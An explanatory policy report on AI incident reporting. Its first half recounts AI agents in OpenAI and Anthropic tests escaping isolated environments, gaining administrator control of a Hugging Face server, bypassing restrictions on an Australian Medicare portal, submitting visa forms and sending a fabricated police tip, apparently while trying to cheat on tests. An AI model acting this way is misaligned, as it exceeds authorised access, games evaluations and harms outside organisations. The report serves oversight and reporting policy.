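The Hugging Face case has the most detailed timeline. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organizations. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. Around 26 May, one of its teams noticed agents with internet access they should not have had. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. Testing resumed two days later.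 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI made one outside report at this stage, on 6 July, when it told the maker of the server software about the flaw its agents had found. Coordinated disclosure worked as intended for the vulnerability, but it gives a developer no reason to mention that its agents are breaking out of their tests.

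Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said it had informed law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. They asked Hugging Face about the credentials on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server. By then, four days had passed since the announcement, although each company held part of the evidence.

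The Australian government waited much longer. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an agent had bypassed access restrictions on a portal for Medicare statistics, according to an Associated Press report relayed by The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent reached patient records, but that the information it did reach was not public.

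OpenAI told Australia about the intrusion into the Medicare portal 84 days after it happened. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company learned only in August of a June probe of an Australian website, according to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*. The spokesperson may have meant a different site, which belongs to a health institute. If OpenAI also learned of the Medicare intrusion in August, it took 44 to 74 days to notice it and then 10 to 40 days to report it.

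The US government cases were milder. One agent used login details it had found online to collect public Census Bureau data, and others reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Another tried and failed to get into the Education Department's civil rights site. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that OpenAI considers none of these a breach. The agencies said they knew of no access to private information and no effect on their systems. OpenAI disclosed the Census Bureau and SEC activity on 25 September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found the Education Department activity.

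In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had told the models they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner left the test machines connected to the internet, according to TechRadar. In October, Anthropic added a case in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy didn't load, so the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website, as described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

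### A security incident or a misalignment?

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion within a day but the wiki case only months later. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI said it treated Hugging Face as a traditional security incident because it affected the security of OpenAI and others. It treated the wiki case as an example of misalignment, similar to behavior it had already described in its research. The two cases therefore went through different internal processes.

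OpenAI said the industry does "not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment", Satter reported for Reuters. The industry does lack one, but that only partly excuses the company's silence. The wiki's owners would have wanted to know about the agents whatever OpenAI called the problem. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki case for weeks, and Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune how closely it resembled what later happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI has since accepted that misalignment can affect outsiders, and SiliconANGLE reported that the company was still notifying parties its models had affected in less serious ways.

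### The victim's report under the playbook

Neither Hugging Face nor Australia had given the agents permission for this access, so it was plainly "without lawful authority", even though OpenAI was entitled to run its own tests.

The rest of the playbook's definition is harder to meet, because the threatened system or information must have some connection with AI. Hugging Face arguably meets this requirement, since its business is hosting models and datasets. A portal for health statistics probably contains no AI, so under a strict reading the Medicare intrusion was a cybersecurity incident but not an *AI* cybersecurity incident, even though an AI agent carried it out. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of slides by a NIST computer scientist, supports this reading. It lists several roles AI can play in an incident and marks "victim or target"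 as the one that meets the definition NIST shares with the playbook.

A US utility in Australia's position could still send the report through CISA's ordinary portal, since any unauthorized access fits the general legal definition of an incident. But the report might then get lost among thousands of reports of ordinary intrusions and never reach the AI group at JCDC.

The published definition at least covers quiet intrusions better than the one CISA used at the June 2024 exercise. According to SecurityWeek, the earlier definition covered only incidents serious enough to disrupt the system's behavior and require intervention. It would not have covered an incident in which an agent copied a few files and left.

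Most of the playbook's checklist would work well for an agent intrusion. There are addresses, times, stolen credentials and techniques, and the MITRE catalogs describe a technique in the same way whoever uses it. The trouble starts with the questions about the attacker:

- **Identity.** In July, Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but not which model powered it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. Even with full information, the answer could be the model, the company running it or the employee who started the test. The checklist asks about a "malicious actor", and none of these quite is one.
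- **Motive.** A victim would probably guess at theft or espionage. OpenAI concluded that its agents were trying to cheat on a test by finding the solutions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). If two investigations with access to the agents' records disagree, a victim can't be expected to know.
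- **Tooling.** Hugging Face could describe what the agents did but not whether they ran on a commercial service or on a model anyone can download. This affects the response, because a commercial provider can shut down an account, while nobody can recall a downloaded model.

"Unknown" is an acceptable answer to all three, and a report with those gaps would still help other victims defend themselves. A confident wrong answer would do more harm than a gap. If Hugging Face had named a criminal group, analysts might have spent weeks linking the case to that group's earlier attacks.

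### What a developer can report, and why it might not

The playbook offers a developer less than it offers a victim. A developer that finds its own agent at fault could send CISA the same technical details as the victim, and would know far more about the model. But an agent that exceeded its instructions does not fit neatly under the headings of CISA's updated incident form. "Insider" may be the closest match, since the agent was running on the developer's network with permission.

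The October practices give developers a more suitable route. Under them, developers should notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised, including third parties that weren't its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. They should also make any reports the law requires, including cyber incident reports to CISA. They can then voluntarily report the agent's behavior, including near misses, to the AI centers at NIST and the NSA, emphasizing what it did without permission and why.

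The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organizations that train or test advanced agents. A TechRadar article criticizes it for offering little advice to victims, none of which were training or testing agents when one intruded on their systems. A utility could be the victim or the organization using the agent. In the earlier example, the electricity company's agent logged in to a supplier's server while compiling a parts list. The company didn't build the model, but it gave the agent the task, and the agencies say only that the practices "may also apply to deployers". Such a company may find its contract with the vendor more useful than the guidance. Participants in NIST's May workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notification, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

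A developer has some reasons to report an intrusion by its agent. The victim may trace the agent anyway, as Hugging Face had begun to do, and early notice lets the victim change passwords before anyone else uses them. National Law Review's lawyers also expect the October practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, so a company that ignored them could look careless in court. But a report comes close to admitting wrongdoing, and it could start a lawsuit, draw prosecutors' attention and frighten customers over an event the victim may never have noticed.

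### Is it an "unauthorized effort"?

No court appears to have decided whether an agent intrusion is a cybersecurity threat under the 2015 Act, so this analysis relies on the Act's wording. To qualify, an action must be one that may result in an "unauthorized effort to adversely impact" a system or its information. The victim plainly didn't authorize the agent. "Effort" is more debatable because it could imply a person with a purpose, but an agent that tries one way in after another for three days is making an effort in the everyday sense.

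Taking private data damages its confidentiality whatever the reason, just as burglary harms homeowners even when the burglar has nothing against them. Another possible objection, that the agents were only trying to do well on a test and not to harm Hugging Face, therefore seems weak.

The question hardly matters for a victim like Hugging Face, because its evidence described vulnerabilities and ways of defeating security controls, which count as indicators anyway. The milder cases are harder to classify under the Act. The visa applications didn't defeat any security controls, because the public can use the State Department's form. The Act's exclusion for violations of consumer terms of service might also apply to some of the government website activity. Transluce's Conrad Stosz told reporters that agents had used "gray-area tactics" and sometimes violated explicit usage policies.

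The developer's logs would get only partial protection. Commands that the agent ran against the victim's system should qualify, since they show the method and the flaw. The parts of the model's written reasoning that show which other systems it tried would probably qualify too. Training records that help explain why the model behaved this way are hardly "necessary" to describe the threat, though they may be the most valuable part of the report for other developers.

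Under the recommended route, a developer that wrote only to NIST and the NSA also might not get immunity, because that comes with a Department of Homeland Security channel and the two agencies belong to the Commerce Department and the Pentagon. The agencies also want developers to give victims timelines and transcripts, but the Act preserves attorney-client privilege only for sharing with the government, and National Law Review notes that the agencies' document doesn't address privilege. A cautious lawyer would therefore send the victim raw logs and withhold the internal investigation.

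Whatever the Act protects, Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI over the intrusion itself.

### Three ways to shorten the delay

The most direct remedy would be to require developers to tell victims within, say, 72 hours, but this would shorten only the wait after the developer finds out. According to TechRadar, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company didn't notice for 72 days. A reporting deadline wouldn't have shortened that delay, but better monitoring might have.

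The main objection to mandatory reporting is legal exposure. If a company has to report whatever it discovers, its lawyers may prefer that it investigate less. Congress could reduce that incentive by barring the use of a report as evidence against the company that sent it, while leaving the victim free to sue on other evidence. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software vendor Emergent, says the White House task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report. The source is weak, and the task force's request doesn't change the law.

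No federal statute appears to require developers to disclose these incidents yet. The task force declared in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael in charge of designing a process, Hoefer reported. OpenAI promised in early September to publish its own reporting framework within weeks, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). In a separate post on outside testing, OpenAI said it planned clearer rules on when it and its testers notify each other. But on 30 November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding "how, when, and what to report".

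A shared contact point would let one office compare reports from both sides. If Hugging Face had sent its evidence there by 16 July, and OpenAI had already reported the trouble on its own server, an analyst might have connected the two reports that day. This assumes OpenAI would have reported a problem it still considered internal.

Such an office could easily receive more reports than it could handle. After July, OpenAI searched the records of millions of model runs. If one run in 10,000 had misused a website, every million runs would produce 100 reports, most of them about agents fetching public pages in slightly improper ways. It would be sensible to require a report only when an agent got past a login or another access restriction. That threshold would include the Medicare portal case but not the visa forms.

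The number of places to report an agent intrusion is growing for now. A developer might write to CISA, NIST, the NSA or any office that Michael's process creates. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident reporting as formal notification to "a designated government body", but nobody has clearly designated one for agent intrusions. NIST is also considering splitting its guidance into one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. An agent intrusion belongs in both, so a victim and a developer could follow different instructions for the same event. Keith (2026) reports in *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* that experts at a 1 December panel,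 which included OpenAI and Comcast, were still urging AI developers and infrastructure providers to cooperate more closely.

**Agent identifiers** would let victims help trace an intrusion. Each agent's traffic could carry a label with the run number and the name of the company that runs the agent. A utility that found the label in its logs could include it in its report, and the company could look up the run within minutes.

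Labels could lead to false attribution, because a criminal could copy OpenAI's label to mislead investigators. A digital signature would make forgery harder, but an agent that has already escaped its limits might drop the label or route its traffic through someone else's service, so a missing label would not rule out OpenAI as the source. Attribution is already uncertain without labels. Transluce found suspicious activity on the websites of the Justice Department and several states but could not firmly link all of it to OpenAI.

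NIST's workshop participants discussed ways to trace agents and manage their credentials, but no federal rule appears to require agents to be labeled. A water utility that finds a strange login can block the address it came from and replace the password, but it may have to wait for a call from the agent's developer to learn that no criminal was involved.

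## Reporting systems that accept any cause

An electricity company that cuts off 100 megawatts of demand in an emergency, enough to supply tens of thousands of homes, must tell the federal government within one hour. The rule applies whether a hacker, an ice storm or a bad forecast left the company short of power. The power and aviation industries have collected reports regardless of cause for decades, so some AI malfunctions probably reach a government office already, though it is less certain that anyone there would notice that AI was involved.

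### The Energy Department's one-hour form

The company files form DOE-417, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*. Its instructions require a report for 27 kinds of event. Ten concern attacks, threats, cyber events or fuel shortages. The other 17 describe an effect on the grid, usually with a threshold in megawatts, minutes or customers.

| Deadline | Examples of events |
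|---|---|
| One hour | Uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts of demand for more than 15 minutes; deliberately cutting off 100 megawatts; a public appeal to save electricity; a cyber event that interrupts operations |
| Six hours | More than 50,000 customers without power for an hour; a cyber event that could affect reliability |
| One day after the company identifies it | An attempt to break into important control systems |
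| 24 hours or the end of the next business day, whichever is later | Complete loss of monitoring or control at a staffed control center for 30 minutes |

A final report is due within 72 hours of the incident. The department estimates that the paperwork takes 1.8 hours on average, and a company that fails to report may have to pay up to $12,531 a day.

The first part of the form is public and covers the place, time, number of customers affected and causes the company ticked. The second part contains a narrative, which the department withholds from the public as far as freedom-of-information law allows. The company chooses whether the department may pass the report to CISA, the electricity sector's ISAC, or that ISAC's parent, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC's *EOP-004-5* (2023), a draft revision of its event-reporting standard, lets a company send NERC a DOE-417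 instead of NERC's own form.

### A bad forecast on the form

Suppose demand on a hot evening reaches 4,000 megawatts, but the electricity company's drifting model forecast only 3,760, which is 6 percent too low. The company's 300 megawatts of reserve are enough to cover the 240-megawatt shortfall, so it pays for expensive power and files no report.

A week later the model makes the same error and a 200-megawatt generator breaks down. The company is now 440 megawatts short, and even after using its whole reserve, it has to cut off 140 megawatts of demand. That exceeds the 100-megawatt threshold, so the company must report within an hour. The reserve would have covered the broken generator if the forecast had been right.

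The list of causes on the form includes weather, equipment failures, operator action and several kinds of attack, but not software or AI. The company would tick the box for a failed generator. It could also tick "Other" and explain the forecast in a comment, but an hour after cutting off customers its staff are likely to be thinking only of the generator. They can send an update later if the engineers trace the forecasting error.

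The case falls outside "cyber event", the category that sounds closer, because the form's glossary limits cyber events to disruptions caused by "unauthorized access" and the company was entitled to run its own model. Part of the instructions would fit, since it covers events on a computer network that jeopardize the availability of the electrical system, but the next sentence describes a cyberattack. An AI agent that broke into a control system and disrupted the grid would count, because it had no authorization, and the company could report it without knowing whether a person had directed the agent.

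DOE-417 therefore accepts reports of serious AI malfunctions but wouldn't reliably record that AI was involved. The department can change that by revising the form, as it recently did for *inverter-based resources*, such as solar farms and batteries, which connect to the grid through power electronics. The American Public Power Association reported that the latest revision added an event for the loss of 500 megawatts from these resources.

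### How the grid learns from an event

An hourly deadline is good for getting help but poor for finding causes, for which NERC has a slower process called event analysis. Companies take part voluntarily, according to *What is Event Analysis?* from WECC, the body that oversees reliability in the western grid. Its examples of qualifying events include the unintended loss of three or more major facilities from a common cause and a system-wide voltage reduction of at least 3 percent for 15 minutes.

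The process usually begins with a report the company has already filed. A member of staff at the regional body then contacts the company, as ReliabilityFirst's *Event Analysis & Reporting* describes for the region around the Great Lakes and the mid-Atlantic. Texas RE's *Reliability 201*, a training presentation, lists the steps that follow:

1. The company and the regional body agree on a category for the event.
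2. They plan the analysis.
3. The company writes a brief report.
4. If the event warrants it, the company also writes a full analysis.
5. They draw up any lessons for other companies.
6. NERC closes the case and begins assigning codes to the causes.

The less detailed documents are open to more people. In the western region, the lessons are public, but readers need an account and a non-disclosure agreement to see the brief and full reports, according to WECC's *Event Analysis Search Results*. The lessons usually describe a company's experience without naming it. NERC's website has every lesson since 2010, according to NERC's *Event Analysis*. Several are about failures in the software that control rooms use to watch the grid.

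This process has handled a solar power problem much like a shared AI malfunction. In August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California briefly disturbed several transmission lines, and about 1,200 megawatts of solar power disconnected. Many inverters had shut down because they misread the disturbance as a fall in the grid's frequency, not because of an attack. NERC and its partners investigated and found the pattern across many solar farms, and NERC alerted other owners so that they could work with manufacturers on the settings.

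The owner of one solar farm could hardly have discovered this alone. A faulty forecasting model used by ten electricity companies might be equally hard to detect, and event analysis could expose it in the same way. But the solar problem was obvious in the physical record because the farms' output dropped at the same moment. Ten bad forecasts on ten different evenings would look unrelated unless the reports named the model.

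The first items in NERC's *Brief Report Template* cover the company, a contact person, the time, the proposed category and a short description that leaves out causes. None of them would record that AI was involved, so the company would have to mention it in a fuller account of the event. The cause codes group events under headings such as design, equipment, human performance and management. An analyst could file an event caused by model drift under any of these, so anyone looking for AI failures later would have to read the reports one by one.

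An event also has to fit a category before a company writes a report. NERC's *ERO Event Analysis Process* (2019) acknowledges that the categories don't cover every possible event, which gives a company some room to volunteer an unusual one. But NERC and the regional bodies both analyze events and enforce reliability standards, so a company may choose its words carefully when its own mistake helped cause the event.

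### Aviation's neutral host

In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

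The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program the next year. However, the FAA can suspend a pilot's license, so pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to it. In 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports, with FAA funding. It has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports. They describe what happened in their own words, and the cause can be fatigue, weather, a confusing display or a software fault. Experienced aviation staff read each report and may call the sender with questions. They then date-stamp the part of the form that carries the sender's name and return it as proof of filing. They remove details that could identify the people or company and add the rest to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts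 the FAA or another body that can fix it.

Senders also get limited immunity. FAA rules bar the agency from using a report in enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension for someone who reported within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not show a lack of competence, and the sender had no other violation in the past five years.

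NASA has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. People report more readily when they fear a penalty, which helps explain the volume but also makes it a poor guide to how often things go wrong. A pilot benefits from filing even if nobody acts on the report, whereas a company that sends CISA the playbook's checklist can only hope for useful information in return.

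Removing names from reports would hide a water plant's identity less well than it hides one flight among thousands. Immunity for operators would also help less. States can discipline the water operators they license, but much of the legal risk falls on the utility and its vendor, and a promise not to punish the operator wouldn't override the vendor's confidentiality clause.

The strongest reason to copy the aviation system is that individuals report to it themselves, so a company's lawyer cannot stop a pilot's report. The operator who waited more than two hours to test for chlorine because the alarm had been wrong before could explain this to a neutral host, and her account might be more candid than her employer's. NASA also runs a similar system for railroad workers, so the method has already been used in another industry.

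### NIST's two workstreams

NIST is considering how to handle AI incidents, whether or not they involve an attacker. Its workshop on 14 May 2026 drew more than 400 participants, and on 2 November it published a summary of their views as Internal Report 8621, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed two workstreams. One would update existing advice on cyber incidents to cover attacks on AI. The other would produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction, focusing on harm to national security and public safety. For the second, their working definition of an incident was one in which the "development, use, or malfunction of an AI system caused harm".

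This definition would cover a dosing model that made people ill, and nobody would have to decide whether anyone lacked lawful authority. But it requires harm, so a bad dose that a person corrected in time would not count. A forecast that only cost money might not count either, depending on how narrowly NIST defines harm. For AI agents, NIST, NSA and CISA have since defined a "near-miss" as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. A similar category for ordinary malfunctions would bring NIST closer to the aviation system, where near misses make up much of the useful material.

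The boundary between the workstreams can also shift. Sean McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, pointed out in his workshop slides that misuse becomes a security matter once a model has guardrails, meaning limits on what it will do. He counts it as a security incident when someone gets a hosted model to answer a request it isn't supposed to answer. A vendor could therefore move an event from one workstream to the other by adding a rule, even if the user's actions and the resulting harm were the same.

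### Gaps in the evidence

ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants found ordinary security monitoring can miss changes in a model's behavior, malicious prompts and unauthorized actions by agents. A network log might show that an agent contacted a server but not why. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce the event, because some AI systems give different outputs under similar conditions. The evidence is often spread among the model's developer, a cloud provider and a reseller, and the operator may have no contractual right to any of it.

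An AI agent is also harder to contain than an infected computer. Disconnecting one machine may achieve little if the agent can still act through other services, so responders have to revoke its passwords and permissions.

More logging would help, but MeriTalk reported that participants saw a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. This conflict is real for a chatbot that customers tell about their unpaid bills, but much weaker for models that run pumps or forecast demand. A dosing model that records twenty readings and settings every minute produces about 10.5 million numbers a year, which would fit on almost any memory card, and few of them would reveal anything about a person. An operator could keep complete records for this kind of AI at very little cost and would mainly need the vendor to supply the model's version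 and inputs in a usable form.

NIST plans to revise several guides in response:

- **SP 800-61**, its guide to incident response, would cover attacks on AI and might get the separate part on malfunctions.
- **SP 800-92**, on managing logs, might cover events in a model's life, such as retraining, and records of where its data came from.
- **SP 800-150**, on sharing cyber threat information, might cover the technical evidence and context that an AI report needs.

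The change to SP 800-150 could matter most to operators, because it could encourage them to share the input conditions and training range missing from the playbook's checklist. But private companies don't have to follow these guides, and a guide can't legally protect a drift log. NIST has set no deadlines for the work, MeriTalk noted, and it may not include the part on malfunctions.

People were asking for this advice before the workshop. A March report by NIST (2026) drew on three workshops in 2025 and found repeated calls for guidance on monitoring AI after deployment, including how to monitor incidents. NIST now plans a standing group of interested organizations to exchange lessons and suggest further guidance. Water and power companies would benefit from joining early, because a group of only AI developers and security companies is unlikely to ask about river conditions.

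A planned international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, would set common data elements for reports of AI incidents. Its drafters have compared systems such as CVE, the Food and Drug Administration's medical device reports, consumer product reports, and the European Union's AI law, according to slides from the NIST workshop. Their list at the time included no forms from the power, water or aviation industries. The medical device reports are still a useful model because manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if it hurt nobody the first time.

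### What developers and public databases collect

Large AI developers share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Forum's slides for the workshop, which NIST published, members share information about exploitable flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and *capabilities of concern* (abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking).

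The Forum's definition of a flaw covers more than security, because it includes flaws that compromise a model's "intended functionality". But the flaw has to be exploitable, and the examples are jailbreaks and poisoned data. A vendor of dosing models would have little to contribute. It probably couldn't join anyway, because the members are companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models.

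The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, and in its slides it warns governments against information-sharing rules that accidentally create reporting obligations. This advice is sensible for infrastructure too, because if an informal warning to an ISAC could start a legal deadline under CIRCIA, a careful company would wait until it knew more before sending one.

Public databases accept a much wider range of events. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects reports of harm from AI, mostly news articles submitted by the public. Editors group the articles about one event under a single number. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development keeps a database that uses software to find similar stories in the news. Both databases contain cases such as chatbots giving dangerous advice and self-driving cars crashing.

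These sources favor events that journalists notice, such as a chatbot's bad answer that is easy to screenshot, over events like a few hours of low chlorine recorded in a water plant's log. An operator could submit its own account, but it would get no legal protection or technical help, and it would embarrass itself and perhaps its vendor.

Turri, of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, suggested three improvements at the workshop. The first is a mandatory repository under federal oversight, with first-hand reports that someone can investigate. The second is a channel that removes the sender's identity, so that engineers can describe a failure without fear of punishment. The third is a database of AI systems, compiled in advance, so that investigators can connect an incident with a system's purpose, inputs and responsible organization.

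Anonymous reports are hard to investigate, which seems to conflict with the aim of building a repository of validated accounts. NASA's staff avoid most of this problem by keeping the sender's name just long enough to ask questions. The database would be the most useful part when plants share a malfunction, because a regulator could use it to find which plants to warn. An attacker could use the same information to choose targets, so it would need better protection than the public registries of government AI that Turri describes.

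### Proposals for a fuller system

Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. It would create a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI and other technologies, according to ExecutiveGov. The board would have no regulatory powers.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, also has five members and no power to regulate. It publishes findings and recommendations, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Companies cooperate partly because any fine would come from a different agency.

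The Department of Homeland Security set up a similar body for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. Its first report was on the Log4j flaw. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025 while they were examining the Salt Typhoon intrusions. A board created by statute would be harder to disband.

An investigation board would suit an event like the Hugging Face intrusion, where two companies each held half of the evidence. It would help less with the drifting forecast, because a board investigates only a few major cases a year and someone has to report them first. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Markey or a colleague would have to reintroduce it.

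Academic designs pay more attention to routine reporting. In 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Mandatory reports would supply consistent data on serious harm, while the other two could pick up events that companies missed or preferred not to mention. In 2025, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim used nine reporting systems from other safety-critical industries to identify the choices a designer faces, including who receives a report, whether near misses count, how anonymous the sender remains, and what happens after a report is made.

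In its slides, the Frontier Model Forum cautions against assuming that a reporting mandate can substitute for the ability to respond. A new AI incident office could receive a perfect report on the dosing model and still have nobody who knows what to tell the other plants.

### Three arrangements compared

The government could fill the gap for AI malfunctions by widening the playbook, by adding questions about AI to the safety reports that sectors already collect, or by creating a separate body for AI incidents.

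| | Wider playbook | AI questions in sector reports | Separate AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Operators and vendors, voluntarily | Whoever reports now, often by law | Developers, vendors, operators and perhaps individual staff |
| What is protected | Cyber threat indicators under the 2015 Act, but few details of a malfunction | Varies; DOE-417 has a partly confidential narrative, while many water records are public | Whatever Congress decides, possibly with immunity like aviation's |
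| Who learns | CISA and the partners it warns | The regulator and, in some sectors, other operators | Users of the same model in any sector |
| Strongest objection | CISA has neither the staff nor the engineering knowledge | Most reports come only after serious effects | Operators must recognize an AI failure before they report it there |

Widening the playbook would be quickest. CISA could add a sentence inviting reports with an unknown cause, and a few lines for input conditions and the model's training range. An operator could then report an incident in the first hours without guessing whether an attacker caused it. CISA could pass confirmed malfunctions to the lead agency for the sector, which would need some way to handle them. But CISA couldn't extend the 2015 Act's protection by editing a playbook, so a company's lawyer would have the same worries. A smaller JCDC would also have more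 reports to read.

The main reason to use sector reports is that they can capture failures that nobody has yet connected with AI. If a plant breaches a water quality rule or a company cuts off its customers, it has to report the effect whether or not it understands the cause. The report could include a question about whether an AI system had recommended or carried out an action that contributed to the failure, with "yes", "no" and "don't know" as the answers, and another about the product and version. Staff would often answer "don't know" at first, but the question might prompt an engineer to check.

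This would still miss cases where the forecast was wrong but the reserve covered the error. Lower thresholds would catch more of them, but would also bring in many reports of ordinary trouble and take up staff time during emergencies. A voluntary channel with a neutral host seems a better way to collect near misses. Regulators would also have to agree on wording, since a bank's "AI system" and a water plant's "automated control" could be the same kind of model.

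A separate body for AI incidents could compare reports from every sector and employ people who know how to test a model, which is also the best argument for an AI-ISAC. Congress could give it the protections that CISA's current channels lack. But an operator who blames a bad reading on a dirty probe would have no reason to contact an AI office. The body would learn most about failures whose cause was already clear, and it would depend on sector regulators for information about the others. Judging by the AI-ISAC, it would also take years to build.

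For malfunctions in infrastructure, the questions in sector reports look like the best place to start, because they cost little and don't require anyone to identify the cause first. The Energy Department put its last proposed revision of DOE-417 out for public comment in August 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Electric Disturbance Events (DOE-417)*, and the form's current approval expires on 31 May 2027. If the department added a question about AI at the renewal, a company could send the answer to CISA, NERC and the electricity sector's ISAC by ticking boxes that are already on the form.
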